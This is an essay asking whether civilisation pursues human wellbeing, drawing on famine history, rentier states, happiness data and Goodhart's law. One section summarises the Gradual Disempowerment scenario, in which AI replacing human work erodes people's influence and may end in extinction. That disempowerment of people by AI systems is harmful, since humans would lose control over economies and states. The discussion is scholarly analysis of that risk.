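The best-known claim that democracy protects wellbeing comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Rulers don't starve in famines, so they need another reason to prevent them. In a democracy, newspapers report the first deaths, opposition parties attack the government, and ministers who do nothing can expect to lose the next election.

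Sen contrasted India with China. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1958 and 1961. No newspaper could report this, and local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. Sen noted that at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. A free press therefore both informs the government and makes inaction politically damaging.

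He also pointed out that famines are usually cheap to stop. They rarely affect more than a tenth of the population, and people often starve because they have lost their income, not because there is no food. When drought hit the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, public works employed up to about five million people, who could then buy food from elsewhere.

Critics have offered several counterexamples. Demographers later estimated that the Maharashtra drought still caused many deaths, perhaps more than 100,000. In Malawi in 2002, hundreds and possibly thousands of people died of hunger under an elected government after officials sold the country's grain reserve. In Niger in 2005, the elected president dismissed reports of famine and said his people looked well fed. The worst case is probably Sudan in 1988, where about 250,000 people died in the south during a civil war, under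 a government elected two years earlier.

Defenders can reply that Sudan and Niger were not functioning democracies. That may be fair, but if a democracy counts as functioning only when it prevents famine, no famine could refute the claim. Sudan suggests a more useful qualification, that a democracy may fail to prevent famine among people whose votes the government doesn't need. Most of the dead there were southerners, and the government depended mostly on northern voters. Similarly, Ireland in the 1840s had MPs in London and a lively press, but few Irish people could vote, and about a million died.

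Sen's mechanism also works best for hunger that makes news. He and the economist Jean Drèze stressed that India was good at stopping famines but bad at reducing ordinary undernourishment. About a third of Indian children under five were still too short for their age in 2019–21, a sign of long-term undernourishment. Constant, mild hunger seldom makes news or forces a minister to resign. The evidence therefore supports the claim that elected governments with a free press rarely let large numbers of their own voters starve, which is narrower than the claim that democracies aim at wellbeing.

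### Emigration, scarce labour and revolt

People who can't vote may still be able to leave. Around three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled. This gave the government a strong reason to improve people's lives, but in August 1961 it instead built the Berlin Wall to stop them from leaving.

Employers have a similar choice when workers are scarce. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348–49. Landlords tried to hold wages at their old level, and Parliament backed them with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. But landlords also poached each other's workers, and over the next century real wages rose and serfdom largely disappeared. Labour was also scarce in much of eastern Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, yet landlords there tied peasants more tightly to the land. The economist Evsey Domar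 argued in 1970 that scarce labour gives landlords a motive for serfdom, since free workers would be expensive. So whether a shortage helps workers depends on whether anyone can stop them from moving.

Fear of revolt can also lead a government either to help people or to repress them. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck banned socialist organisations in 1878, then tried to win over their supporters with health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age pensions in 1889. German workers gained a great deal from the insurance, but Bismarck was trying to keep order and was just as ready to use the police.

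These cases fail the feedback test for wellbeing. The supply of workers or the security of the rulers, rather than wellbeing, returned to its old level after the disturbance. The easiest way to restore it was sometimes to treat people better and sometimes to build a wall.

### Pursuing wellbeing or needing people

If rulers and employers treat people well because they need them, wellbeing is a by-product and could disappear along with the need. We can look for evidence where people stopped being useful. In the early nineteenth century, landlords on Scotland's west coast made large profits from kelp, seaweed that their tenants burned to make an ingredient of soap and glass. The tenants were poor even then, but the landlords needed their labour, so they supported a law of 1803 that made emigrating more expensive, officially to protect passengers. After cheaper foreign supplies ruined the kelp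 trade in the 1820s, many estates evicted their tenants to make room for sheep, and some paid the tenants' fares to Canada.

Pensioners in rich democracies, however, are evidence that a vote and a legal claim may be able to protect people whose labour nobody needs. Governments spend a large share of their budgets on pensioners, who have stopped working and will never fight in a war. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and many have a legal claim to support because they paid into the system for decades.

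In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that such protection would last if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position. They argue that there are two reasons why economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought. They think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, but it is hard to notice because we have never lived without it.

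People have money to spend mainly because others will pay for their work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of it. Companies that want this money have to make things people will buy.

Culture depends on people in a different way, because a belief or custom needs people to hold it and pass it on. One that destroys its followers therefore tends to disappear with them. This is only a loose limit, and many harmful customs have lasted for centuries. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to natural selection, which favours whatever helps animals reproduce but still leaves most of them able to feed themselves and avoid injury.

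States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend the vote. Even a dictator relies on police officers who could refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the state's service to its people is "a byproduct of their dependence on human participation and support". This probably overstates the history, since people also demanded schools and votes because they wanted them. But workers and soldiers were in a good position to make such demands, unlike the kelp burners after their trade collapsed.

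### If people were no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about what would happen if AI could do nearly all human work more cheaply. Its scenario doesn't require AI to rebel, because each decision to replace people makes sense to whoever makes it. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose influence. National income grows quickly, but a growing share goes to computing facilities and other things that serve no human purpose. Wages might even rise at first. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them. Elections continue, but ministers rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to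 listen to workers, and one with automated police has less reason to fear protests.

In the harsher version, the economy is very rich and entertainment might be almost free, but people can't afford necessities. AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, which could end in human extinction.

The failure of these predictions would count against the theory. If AI took over most paid work in a country but its citizens kept their share of spending and still changed policies by voting, deliberate control would have been enough.

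One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. If AI can do the rest as well, there may be no other work for people to move into. That is a good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, though it doesn't show that the pattern will end.

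Another is that people would notice and use the state to protect themselves, for example by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the burden to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, but it would no longer need their taxes. Companies would also spend their growing wealth on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades. So a basic income is not a complete solution, but a government that has lost its economic reasons to care about voters can still fear losing an election, at least while votes are honestly counted.

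People might also keep control by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English aristocrats owned most of the country's wealth before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports only the milder version, because the aristocrats lost influence slowly and most went on living in large houses. The more serious problem is that billions of people own almost nothing.

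Kulveit and colleagues think it wouldn't be enough for AI systems to do what people ask, even though such systems might warn people in time. Each system could follow its instructions perfectly while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want. Similarly, Pigou's drivers all got good value from their cars and still wasted an hour, because they had no way to agree on a different arrangement. Cheap, trustworthy negotiators might have found them one, and *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

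*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. A country where most workers had lost their incomes might have strikes, sabotage or a change of government long before the machines could manage without people, and any of these could slow the technology down. But the kelp burners had no such chance. Whether people can interrupt the process depends on how quickly they lose the power to do so and whether they see it coming.

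### Countries that live on oil

Every state so far has needed people, but some have managed without taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of rentier states, which get most of their income from abroad, such as from oil. Their governments don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

Equatorial Guinea fits this description well. After oil companies found large reserves there in the 1990s, it became one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but most of its people stayed poor and President Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in 1979, remained in office. Norway does not fit, because it has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy with generous public services. Norwegian men and women had all been able to vote since 1913, so when the oil arrived they could decide what to do with it.

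Larger comparisons are disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with a lot of oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and concluded in 2011 that oil had generally not made them more authoritarian, which suggests that many oil dictatorships would have been dictatorships without oil.

Kuwait is harder to explain with the dependence argument. Its citizens pay no income tax and the state hardly needs their labour, yet it gives them free health care and, for most who want one, a government job. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of the population and do most of the work. The economy would stop without them, but they can't vote, and employers can replace any one of them with another migrant. If being needed protected people, the foreigners should be treated better than the citizens. Citizenship seems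 to matter more, although it doesn't guarantee political influence, as the emir showed when he suspended parliament in 2024.

Oil states are also a mild test, because they still need people to guard the palace, staff the ministries and load the tankers. In 1979, strikes by Iranian oil workers helped bring down the Shah. A ruler whose machines did all this work would have no strikes to fear, so we can't judge even from Norway's success how well votes and laws would protect people if their labour weren't needed.

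## Judging the goal by results: the record of human wellbeing

Many people argue that civilisation must aim at wellbeing because people's lives have improved enormously, but they never look for a mechanism. To judge this argument, we need to decide when results are evidence of a goal, and then check the results. People often go wrong by starting the record in 1800, or by ignoring everything else that has risen since.

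### The purpose of a system is what it does

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), gave this way of arguing its best-known slogan. In a 1979 book, he wrote that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in claiming that a system exists to do something it constantly fails to do. In *What is cybernetics?* (2002), the text of a lecture, he called the maxim "bald fact" and a better starting point than people's good intentions.

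Beer's examples were partly jokes. His car's manufacturer moved spare parts between garages so slowly that other parts broke while he waited. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in parts, but Beer saw a system for not supplying them. He also lived forty miles from a main-line station, and concluded that the railways' purpose was to discourage him from travelling by train. He admitted that this was absurd, and took it to show that purposes depend on the observer. Quality Digest quotes him as writing that "a good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions," but two good observers could still disagree about the purpose of the same garage.

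In 2025 the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticised the maxim. He wrote that it implies the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is to cure two-thirds of them, and the purpose of the Ukrainian army is to fight Russia to a stalemate. The hospital is trying to cure everyone, but cancer is hard to cure, and the Ukrainian army is trying to win, but it faces a Russian army that is also trying to win.

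Hundreds of readers replied, and Alexander (2025) sets out their most popular defence in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the maxim's initials). The defence is that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at another purpose. Alexander agrees, but thinks the slogan encourages people to assume there is one without checking.

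One of his examples is homelessness in San Francisco. Some groups there build shelters, while others stop the police from forcing people into them. Both do what they say they do, and their efforts partly cancel out. Someone who treats them as one system for preserving homelessness will understand the situation less well. The same mistake is even easier to make about civilisation, because it includes nearly every pair of opponents.

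Aashish Reddy (2025) argues in *Come On Scott Alexander* that the maxim works, and results show a system's purpose, when the system could get different results by changing its structure. A civil service that punishes mistakes and rewards caution could change its rules, so we can infer its purpose from its slowness. We can't make the same inference from a hospital's failure to cure every cancer, because no change of structure would let it do so.

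Reddy's condition is a good start, but it leaves out what people know. In 1846 about 11 per cent of the mothers in one Vienna maternity clinic died, mostly of infections that doctors carried from the autopsy room. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 only about 1 per cent died. The clinic could have had much better results all along, but nobody knew how, so the earlier deaths don't show that its purpose was to kill mothers. A failure is evidence of a different purpose only when people know a cheap way to avoid it and don't use it. Even then, they may disbelieve the evidence, as many of Semmelweis's colleagues did.

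### When results do support a goal

Alexander's own test of a purpose is whether it predicts behaviour. Suppose a hospital's cure rate is about to rise from 66 to 70 per cent. If its purpose were to cure 66 per cent of patients, it should welcome a plan to keep the rate down by getting its best surgeon drinking again. Any real hospital would reject that plan, and would adopt a cheap treatment that raised the rate further. We therefore predict the hospital's behaviour correctly if we assume it aims to cure as many patients as possible rather than two-thirds of them.

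To apply this test to civilisation, we need cases where something pushed wellbeing down and we can see how people responded. South Africa is a good example. Life expectancy there fell from about 63 years in 1990 to about 54 in 2005, mainly because of HIV. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that the virus caused AIDS, and his government was slow to provide drugs. Campaigners sued the government and won in 2002, Indian companies sold cheap copies of the drugs, and foreign governments paid for many of them. By 2019 life expectancy was about 66.

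People restored the earlier level in several ways, despite resistance from the state. This is better evidence of a goal than a century of steady improvement would be, but the goal is keeping people alive, which is only part of wellbeing.

A steady improvement is weaker evidence because we would also expect it under rival goals. Suppose we think civilisation is equally likely to aim at wellbeing or at income. If it aims at wellbeing, there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that lives would have got longer since 1800. If it aims at income, the chance might also be 80 per cent, because richer people can buy better food and cleaner water. By Bayes' rule, the two goals then remain equally likely after we learn that lives got longer.

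### Two good centuries

The improvement is real and very large. Global life expectancy at birth was about 29 years in 1800 and about 73 in 2023. The 1800 figure was so low mainly because about 43 per cent of children died before they were five, compared with fewer than 4 per cent in 2023.

Extreme poverty has fallen too. The economic historian Michalis Moatsos estimated in 2021 that the share of people who couldn't afford adequate food, a little heating and a small place to live fell from about three-quarters in 1820 to about a tenth in 2018. The World Bank, which now sets the poverty line at three dollars a day, also puts the share in 2025 at about a tenth.

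The early figures are partly guesswork, because most countries kept few records. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argued in 2023 that extreme poverty was not normal before the nineteenth century. They used wages, heights and death rates to argue that colonial rule and the spread of capitalism made life worse in many regions, and that much of the later progress was a recovery. If they are right, the line on the graph should start higher and dip before it rises. Even then, child death rates have fallen far below any that historians have found in earlier societies.

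Nobody asked people in 1800 to rate their lives, but we can calculate how happy they would have needed to be to match us over a lifetime. Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives* reports that people in the median country rated their lives at 5.9 out of 10 in 2024. Multiplying this by a life expectancy of 73 years gives about 431. To reach the same total with a life expectancy of 29 years, people in 1800 would have needed an average rating of nearly 15, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. So if wellbeing means happiness over a whole life, it has almost certainly risen. This calculation assumes that a life rated zero is worth nothing, rather than being worse than nothing.

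### What farming did to health

The record looks very different if it starts about 12,000 years ago, when people began to farm and their health seems to have got worse in many places. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues studied the bones and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans, using the DNA to account for genetic differences in height between populations. They found that early farmers were about 4 centimetres shorter than expected from their genes and the heights of earlier people. Children who are often ill or hungry grow less, so this difference is a sign of more illness or hunger in childhood.

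Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois, shows something similar. After the people there took up maize farming, their skeletons had more tooth defects and more damage from infection and anaemia. Researchers estimated that life expectancy at birth had fallen from about 26 years to 19. Farmers relied on a few starchy crops and lived close together, which helped diseases spread.

However, sick-looking skeletons can be misleading. In 1992 James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a disease takes time to mark a bone, so someone who dies of an infection within a week leaves a healthier-looking skeleton than someone who survives it for years. More damage could therefore mean that people had become better at surviving disease. Estimates of life expectancy are also uncertain, because a growing population has more children and so buries more of them, even if each child's chances of survival stay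 the same.

These objections weaken the case against farming but do not reverse it, since few researchers now think the first farmers were healthier than the hunters before them. Farming did feed many more people, though. A larger number of shorter and sicker lives might count as progress if the goal is total wellbeing, but not if the goal is average wellbeing.

### How people rate their lives now

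Worldwide surveys of life satisfaction cover only about twenty years. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, compares people's ratings of their lives on a 0-to-10 ladder in 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. Among the 136 countries with enough data, average scores clearly rose in 79 and clearly fell in 41. Most of the 21 countries that gained a point or more are in central and eastern Europe. Eight countries, mostly in or near war zones, lost more than a point, and Afghanistan's average is now 1.4.

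Gallup counts people as thriving if they rate their present life at 7 or more and expect to be at 8 or more in five years, and as suffering if both ratings are 4 or less. In the median country, 33 per cent of adults were thriving in 2024 and 7 per cent were suffering, down from 12 per cent in 2014. In South Asia only 11 per cent were thriving, and that share has not risen since 2007. The worldwide figures in Gallup's *Life Evaluation Index* are 29 per cent thriving and 12 per cent suffering.

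Because the definition includes people's expectations, the share counted as thriving can rise when people become more hopeful, even if their lives stay the same. Gallup found that increases in thriving over the past decade were linked to economic optimism, satisfaction with personal freedom and a belief that children have good lives. They were much less closely linked to gains on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The link with optimism is probably due in part to how thriving is defined.

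Ladder scores fell clearly in fifteen Western industrial countries and rose clearly in only four. Young people account for much of the decline in some of these countries. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the scores of people under 25 fell by an average of 0.86 points, while that age group became happier in 85 of the 136 countries. *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010* (Witters, 2026) reports that the share of American adults under 30 who are thriving is 20 percentage points below its peak.

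Trends in how people feel also differ from trends in how they judge their lives. Helliwell and colleagues find that negative emotions are becoming more common in every region of the world, even though people in most countries rate their lives more highly than before. A hedonist and a desire theorist could therefore disagree about whether life improved over the same twenty years.

### The Easterlin dispute

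Economists have argued for fifty years about whether economic growth makes people happier. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin compared surveys of Americans from 1946 to 1970. In any one year, richer people were happier than poorer ones. But average happiness was no higher in 1970 than in the 1940s, though the country had become much richer. This became known as the Easterlin paradox.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008, using Gallup's 2006 survey of more than 130 countries and decades of similar surveys from Europe and Japan. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied, with no income level above which satisfaction stopped rising. Equal percentage differences in income went with similar gains, so doubling income from $1,000 to $2,000 a year was associated with about as much extra satisfaction as doubling it from $25,000 to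 $50,000. Satisfaction in Japan had seemed flat partly because the survey's wording changed several times. Between those changes, it rose with income. Stevenson and Wolfers accepted that Americans had not become happier.

Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in 2020 that such critics confuse the short run with the long run. People become less satisfied in a recession and recover when it ends. In eastern Europe, for example, incomes and satisfaction both collapsed after communism fell, then rose again. A survey that began at the low point would show income and happiness rising together, but it would be measuring a recovery. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore compared long-run growth rates and found no significant link between growth in income and growth in happiness. A similar 2010 study by Easterlin and other colleagues followed 37 countries for 12 to 34 years.

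Easterlin's explanation is that people compare themselves with others. A pay rise feels good to a teacher whose friends didn't get one. If everyone's pay rises by the same amount, the teacher is no further ahead.

The dispute has lasted partly because the effect would be hard to detect even if it existed. In Gallup's 2006 data, countries with twice the national income had ladder scores about half a point higher. A country that grows by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double its income, so if the same pattern held over time, its score would rise by only about 0.014 points a year. Gallup usually asks about 1,000 people in each country, and individual answers vary by around 2 points, so chance alone can easily move the national average by 0.06 points from one year to the next. A study that finds no significant link over fifteen or twenty years therefore doesn't show that no link exists.

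The American case is harder to explain away because income per person roughly tripled between 1946 and 2014, which should have raised satisfaction noticeably but didn't. China's record also conflicts with the expectation that growth brings happiness quickly. Easterlin and colleagues found in 2012 that Chinese life satisfaction had fallen and only partly recovered over two decades in which consumption per person rose about fourfold. Helliwell and colleagues now list China among the countries with the largest gains, but their comparison starts in 2006–2010, after the worst of that fall. The two findings are compatible, but either would be misleading on its own.

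It seems likely that income helps, but that other things can easily outweigh it. Helliwell and colleagues estimate the links between ladder scores and six features of a country. If the other five stay the same, doubling national income goes with a rise of about 0.2 points, and raising the share of people who have someone to count on from 80 to 90 per cent goes with a rise of nearly 0.3. These are correlations, and happier people may also make friends more easily. But if the estimates are roughly right, a country could double its income and still become less satisfied if its people grew lonelier.

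### Why a rising trend is not enough

Human beings have existed for about 300,000 years, and the great improvement in their health has happened in less than the last thousandth of that time. A defender could answer that a process can have a goal long before reaching it, as a torpedo does before it hits a ship. But a torpedo steers back when it goes off course, whereas life expectancy probably stayed between 20 and 40 years from the start of farming until the nineteenth century, and for most of that time nothing pushed it steadily upwards.

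A better defence is that people always wanted their children to live but didn't know how to save them until they learned about germs and vaccines. Parents in 1700 surely cared as much as parents do now. This is plausible, and it explains why child survival improved when it did. However, the aim it describes belongs to parents, doctors and some governments, so it explains the improvement without giving civilisation an aim of its own.

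Many other things have risen over the same two centuries. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have increased roughly a thousandfold since 1800, more steeply than any measure of wellbeing. We don't conclude that civilisation aims to emit carbon dioxide, because we know it is a by-product of making heat and power. Longer lives could be partly a by-product too. For example, mill owners produced cheap cotton to sell, but it also made clothes easier to wash, which probably reduced the spread of disease.

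Two authors use the recent improvement in human wellbeing as a sign of where humanity is heading. One is Thane Ruthenis, who imagines pizza-lovers and seafood-lovers taking turns to rule, so that their opposing aims cancel out and only their shared goal remains. His account doesn't fit the timing of the improvement. Power changed hands constantly in ancient Egypt and medieval China, so by his reasoning ordinary people's lives should have been improving for thousands of years. He could say that knowledge had to build up first, but then knowledge explains the improvement and the alternation of rulers adds little.

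Growiec also treats recent improvement as a sign of direction, but his own claim that humanity loves risk is a reason for caution, because a trend that continued partly by luck is weaker evidence of where a process is heading. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer talked him out of it. If a nuclear war had followed, life expectancy would have collapsed, even though everything that had raised it until then would have been the same.

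### Chasing a measure and losing what it stood for

Even where people aim at wellbeing, competition can pull them away from it. People who run a competition need something they can measure, so they use a proxy, such as a hospital's patient numbers in place of its patients' health. The competitors then work to improve their score on the proxy. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) uses a computer model to study how far this process goes.

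Imagine 100 clinics that compete for patients. Each puts in some effort, e, and has a way of working that Braganza represents as an angle, θ. At 0° the clinic works only on the proxy, say by advertising and rushing appointments. The goal, health, lies at a second angle, g, which shows how good the proxy is. At g = 0° the proxy and the goal are identical, and at 90° working purely on the proxy does nothing for health. The clinic's results are:

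proxy score = e × cos(θ)

contribution to health = e × cos(g − θ)

With a fairly good proxy (g = 45°) and an effort of 10, this gives:

| How the clinic works | Proxy score | Contribution to health |
|---|---|---|
| Only for patient numbers (0°) | 10 | 7.1 |
| Halfway between (22.5°) | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Only for health (45°) | 7.1 | 10 |

If a clinic needs a score of 9 to survive, the one that does most for health is in danger of closing. It can work harder to catch up, but the extra effort is a strain, and in the model some clinics become discouraged and do less. Clinics below the cut-off sometimes close. Each one that closes is replaced by a copy of a successful clinic with a small random change in how it works. Over many rounds the whole group drifts towards pursuing the proxy, even though everyone in it cares about health.

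In an earlier model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, competitors drifted to the worst practices. In Braganza's model, they stop short of that because they also get some satisfaction from doing good work. Where the drift stops depends mainly on how strong that satisfaction is and how good the proxy is. Fiercer competition speeds up the drift but hardly changes where it ends. Competitors stay closer to the goal when they can choose their own way of working rather than only inherit it.

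The drift can do harm if the proxy is bad. If g is 135°, a clinic that works only to increase patient numbers contributes −7.1 to health, perhaps by performing unnecessary operations.

Braganza suggests that rich economies as a whole have drifted like this, with income as the proxy and wellbeing as the goal. His evidence is that each extra dollar adds less wellbeing as a country gets richer, while the environmental damage from growth keeps rising in proportion. But Stevenson and Wolfers found the same flattening curve and concluded that growth still helps, so the curve alone can't settle whether economies have drifted from wellbeing. The model also assumes that society set up the competition to serve a goal. This is true of school exams and research grants, but nobody set up the world economy to serve wellbeing, so the model can't show that civilisation had a goal, only how one could be lost.

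In 2023 Braganza and three colleagues, Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and Dakota McCoy, extended the idea to brains, animals and companies. In one of their examples, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid people for rat tails in 1902 to reduce the number of rats. Officials soon saw live rats without tails, because people were cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed. The four researchers describe a treadmill in which the people in charge keep replacing the measure and everyone else keeps finding ways around the new one. Replacing national income with a better index could start the same cycle.

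In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a new school test and promised cash rewards to schools whose scores rose enough. Between 1992 and 1994, the reading scores of fourth-graders, who are about ten, rose by around three-quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain for two years. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared this with results from a national reading test that carried no rewards. Kentucky's fourth-graders had not improved at all on that test, so the schools had raised scores on the state's test without making the children better readers.

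Social media may affect wellbeing in a similar way, with time spent on an app serving as a proxy for what people get out of it. Helliwell and colleagues find that among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, light users of social media are more satisfied with life than heavy users. In Latin America, using platforms built for keeping in touch is associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms where an algorithm picks the content tends to go with less. The link with heavy use may exist because unhappy teenagers scroll more, and Helliwell and colleagues doubt that social media explains the large falls in wellbeing among young people in English-speaking countries. In Britain and Ireland, girls' sense of belonging at school makes about four times as much difference to their life satisfaction as their use of social media.

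In an experiment that Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023, American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. But they would have paid $28 on average to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. Many of them were on TikTok mainly because everyone else was, so the company could keep gaining users with a product that those users would rather nobody had.

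## Comparing wellbeing with power, control and growth

The long improvement since 1800 fits wellbeing, power, control and growth as possible goals of civilisation. To compare them, we need cases where what is good for people differs from what makes a group stronger or richer. These comparisons usually go wrong when the rival goal is so broad that it fits whatever happens.

### Control

Growiec proposes control as civilisation's goal. He argues that people generally try to control the world around them as much as possible. In his account, they do this by surviving and having children, gathering resources, using them efficiently, and looking for new ways to do all of this. He takes the list from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that such things would be useful to an AI system with almost any final goal.

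The same argument makes the claim about people hard to test. If almost any goal gives people a reason to gather resources, we learn very little about their goals by watching them do so. A woman who saves half her salary may want power, an early retirement or a good school for her daughter. Growiec concedes that everything we know about humanity's deeper aims comes from its pursuit of such means, which "may after all follow from almost any final goal".

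Better evidence comes from people who give up money for control that brings them nothing else. In a 2014 experiment by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, many people kept a decision for themselves even though they would probably have earned more by handing it over. So people seem to value control for its own sake, but they are far from maximising it, since they also give some up when they marry, have children or retire from jobs in which they gave the orders.

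Growiec's account also needs to rule out some possible observations. He says the drive for control led people to have as many children as possible until about the nineteenth or twentieth century, and then to have fewer and educate them better. Because the account treats both large and small families as supporting evidence, neither is much of a test of it.

Growiec makes a stronger case that people's local efforts don't add up to what is best for everyone. Where people have similar amounts of power, they can end up like the drivers on Pigou's roads. Where power is unequal, the people at the top can impose a solution, but they fail to use what their subordinates know and usually take the largest share. Growiec thinks democracy and the rule of law have limited both problems, but he worries that new technology gives people new powers faster than institutions can adapt.

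He then asks what humanity would want if it could coordinate perfectly, and uses Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition to answer. He thinks humanity would still seek control over as much of the universe's matter and energy as possible, over illness and death, and, through science, over whatever people can learn to predict.

This doesn't follow from the claim that each person seeks control. Suppose two neighbouring countries each keep 500 tanks because the other does. If their governments could coordinate perfectly, they would scrap most of the tanks, because much of their reason for wanting control was fear of each other. Control over nature would still be useful, but how much people wanted would depend on what they wanted it for. Villagers who wanted it to get rid of malaria, for example, might not also want control of a galaxy.

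Growiec also leaves open whose wellbeing would count. He describes how people's concern has widened from a band of about thirty to a village, a nation and finally everyone. But he suspects this may have happened because industrial economies needed skilled workers, in which case concern could narrow again.

### Military and economic power

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind, describes a mechanism that depends less on what people want. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed a saying among historians that technology only opens a door, and replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new weapon or machine for a while, but if a neighbour adopts it and grows stronger, the group has to copy the neighbour or risk losing its land and resources.

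His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government restricted contact with foreigners and brought gunmakers under central control. Villagers went on using guns against wild boar, so Dafoe overstates the loss when he says the Japanese lost the technology altogether. But Japan's military did fall far behind Europe's. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen. The new government built railways, factories and a conscript army, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

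In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that over two centuries, countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among several states than when one or two dominated. They think this is because leaders who face more rivals are more afraid of attack or coercion. But there is only one international system to study, so it is hard to rule out that periods of strong rivalry had other things in common that sped up adoption.

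Competition also leaves more room for choice than Dafoe's image of a door suggests. *No True Scotland* describes premodern societies that took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths were workable than we tend to assume. The Incas, for example, ran an empire of around ten million people without wheeled transport, and kept accounts with knotted strings. But Spaniards with horses and steel conquered them, helped by local allies and smallpox.

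### What made societies large and complex

The largest test of the idea that war builds states uses Seshat, a databank on past societies. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) covers 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The researchers tried 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, to see which predicted how large a society would be a century later, how many levels its hierarchy would have, and how specialised its government would be.

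Several of the 17 were services that might make a state useful to its people, such as roads, water supplies, food stores and markets. If states grew because they provided these services, the services should have predicted growth, but they didn't. The consistent predictors were farming and warfare, and the strongest was the arrival of iron and cavalry. Turchin and colleagues compared models using a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra predictors. A model more than 10 points behind the best one has essentially no support, and the best models that combined farming with services and trade were 23 to 63 points behind.

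Leaving out random variation, their equation for the size of a society is:

Sₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2Sₜ − 0.04Sₜ² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C

S is size on a scale where each unit is a tenfold increase, and t is time in centuries. A is the harvest in tonnes per hectare, and L is the number of years since farming began in the region. C is 0 in a region with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 in a region with both.

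If farmers harvest one tonne per hectare, their ancestors began farming 3,000 years ago, and both figures stay fixed, a society's size settles at about 4.6 on a base-10 log scale without iron and cavalry. With them it settles at about 6.0, which makes the society nearly thirty times as large. About two-thirds of the rise takes four centuries. This fits the history of Eurasia, where very large empires appeared in each major region three or four centuries after cavalry did.

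In *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, Galor (2026) criticises later work by Turchin that uses the same databank. He points out that the data contain no direct measure of cooperation and include more information about societies that survived wars than about those that war destroyed. He also thinks that people who cooperate well are more likely to go to war, so cooperation may cause the wars rather than result from them.

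Turchin and colleagues answer part of this well by pointing out that people without states invented mounted warfare, on the steppes north of the Black Sea, so large states can't have caused it. Iron is a less convincing measure of war, because farmers also used it for ploughs and axes. An earlier Seshat study, *Rise of the war machines*, merged iron and cavalry into one variable because the two spread so closely together that their effects are hard to separate. Some of the apparent effect of war may therefore be an effect of better farming.

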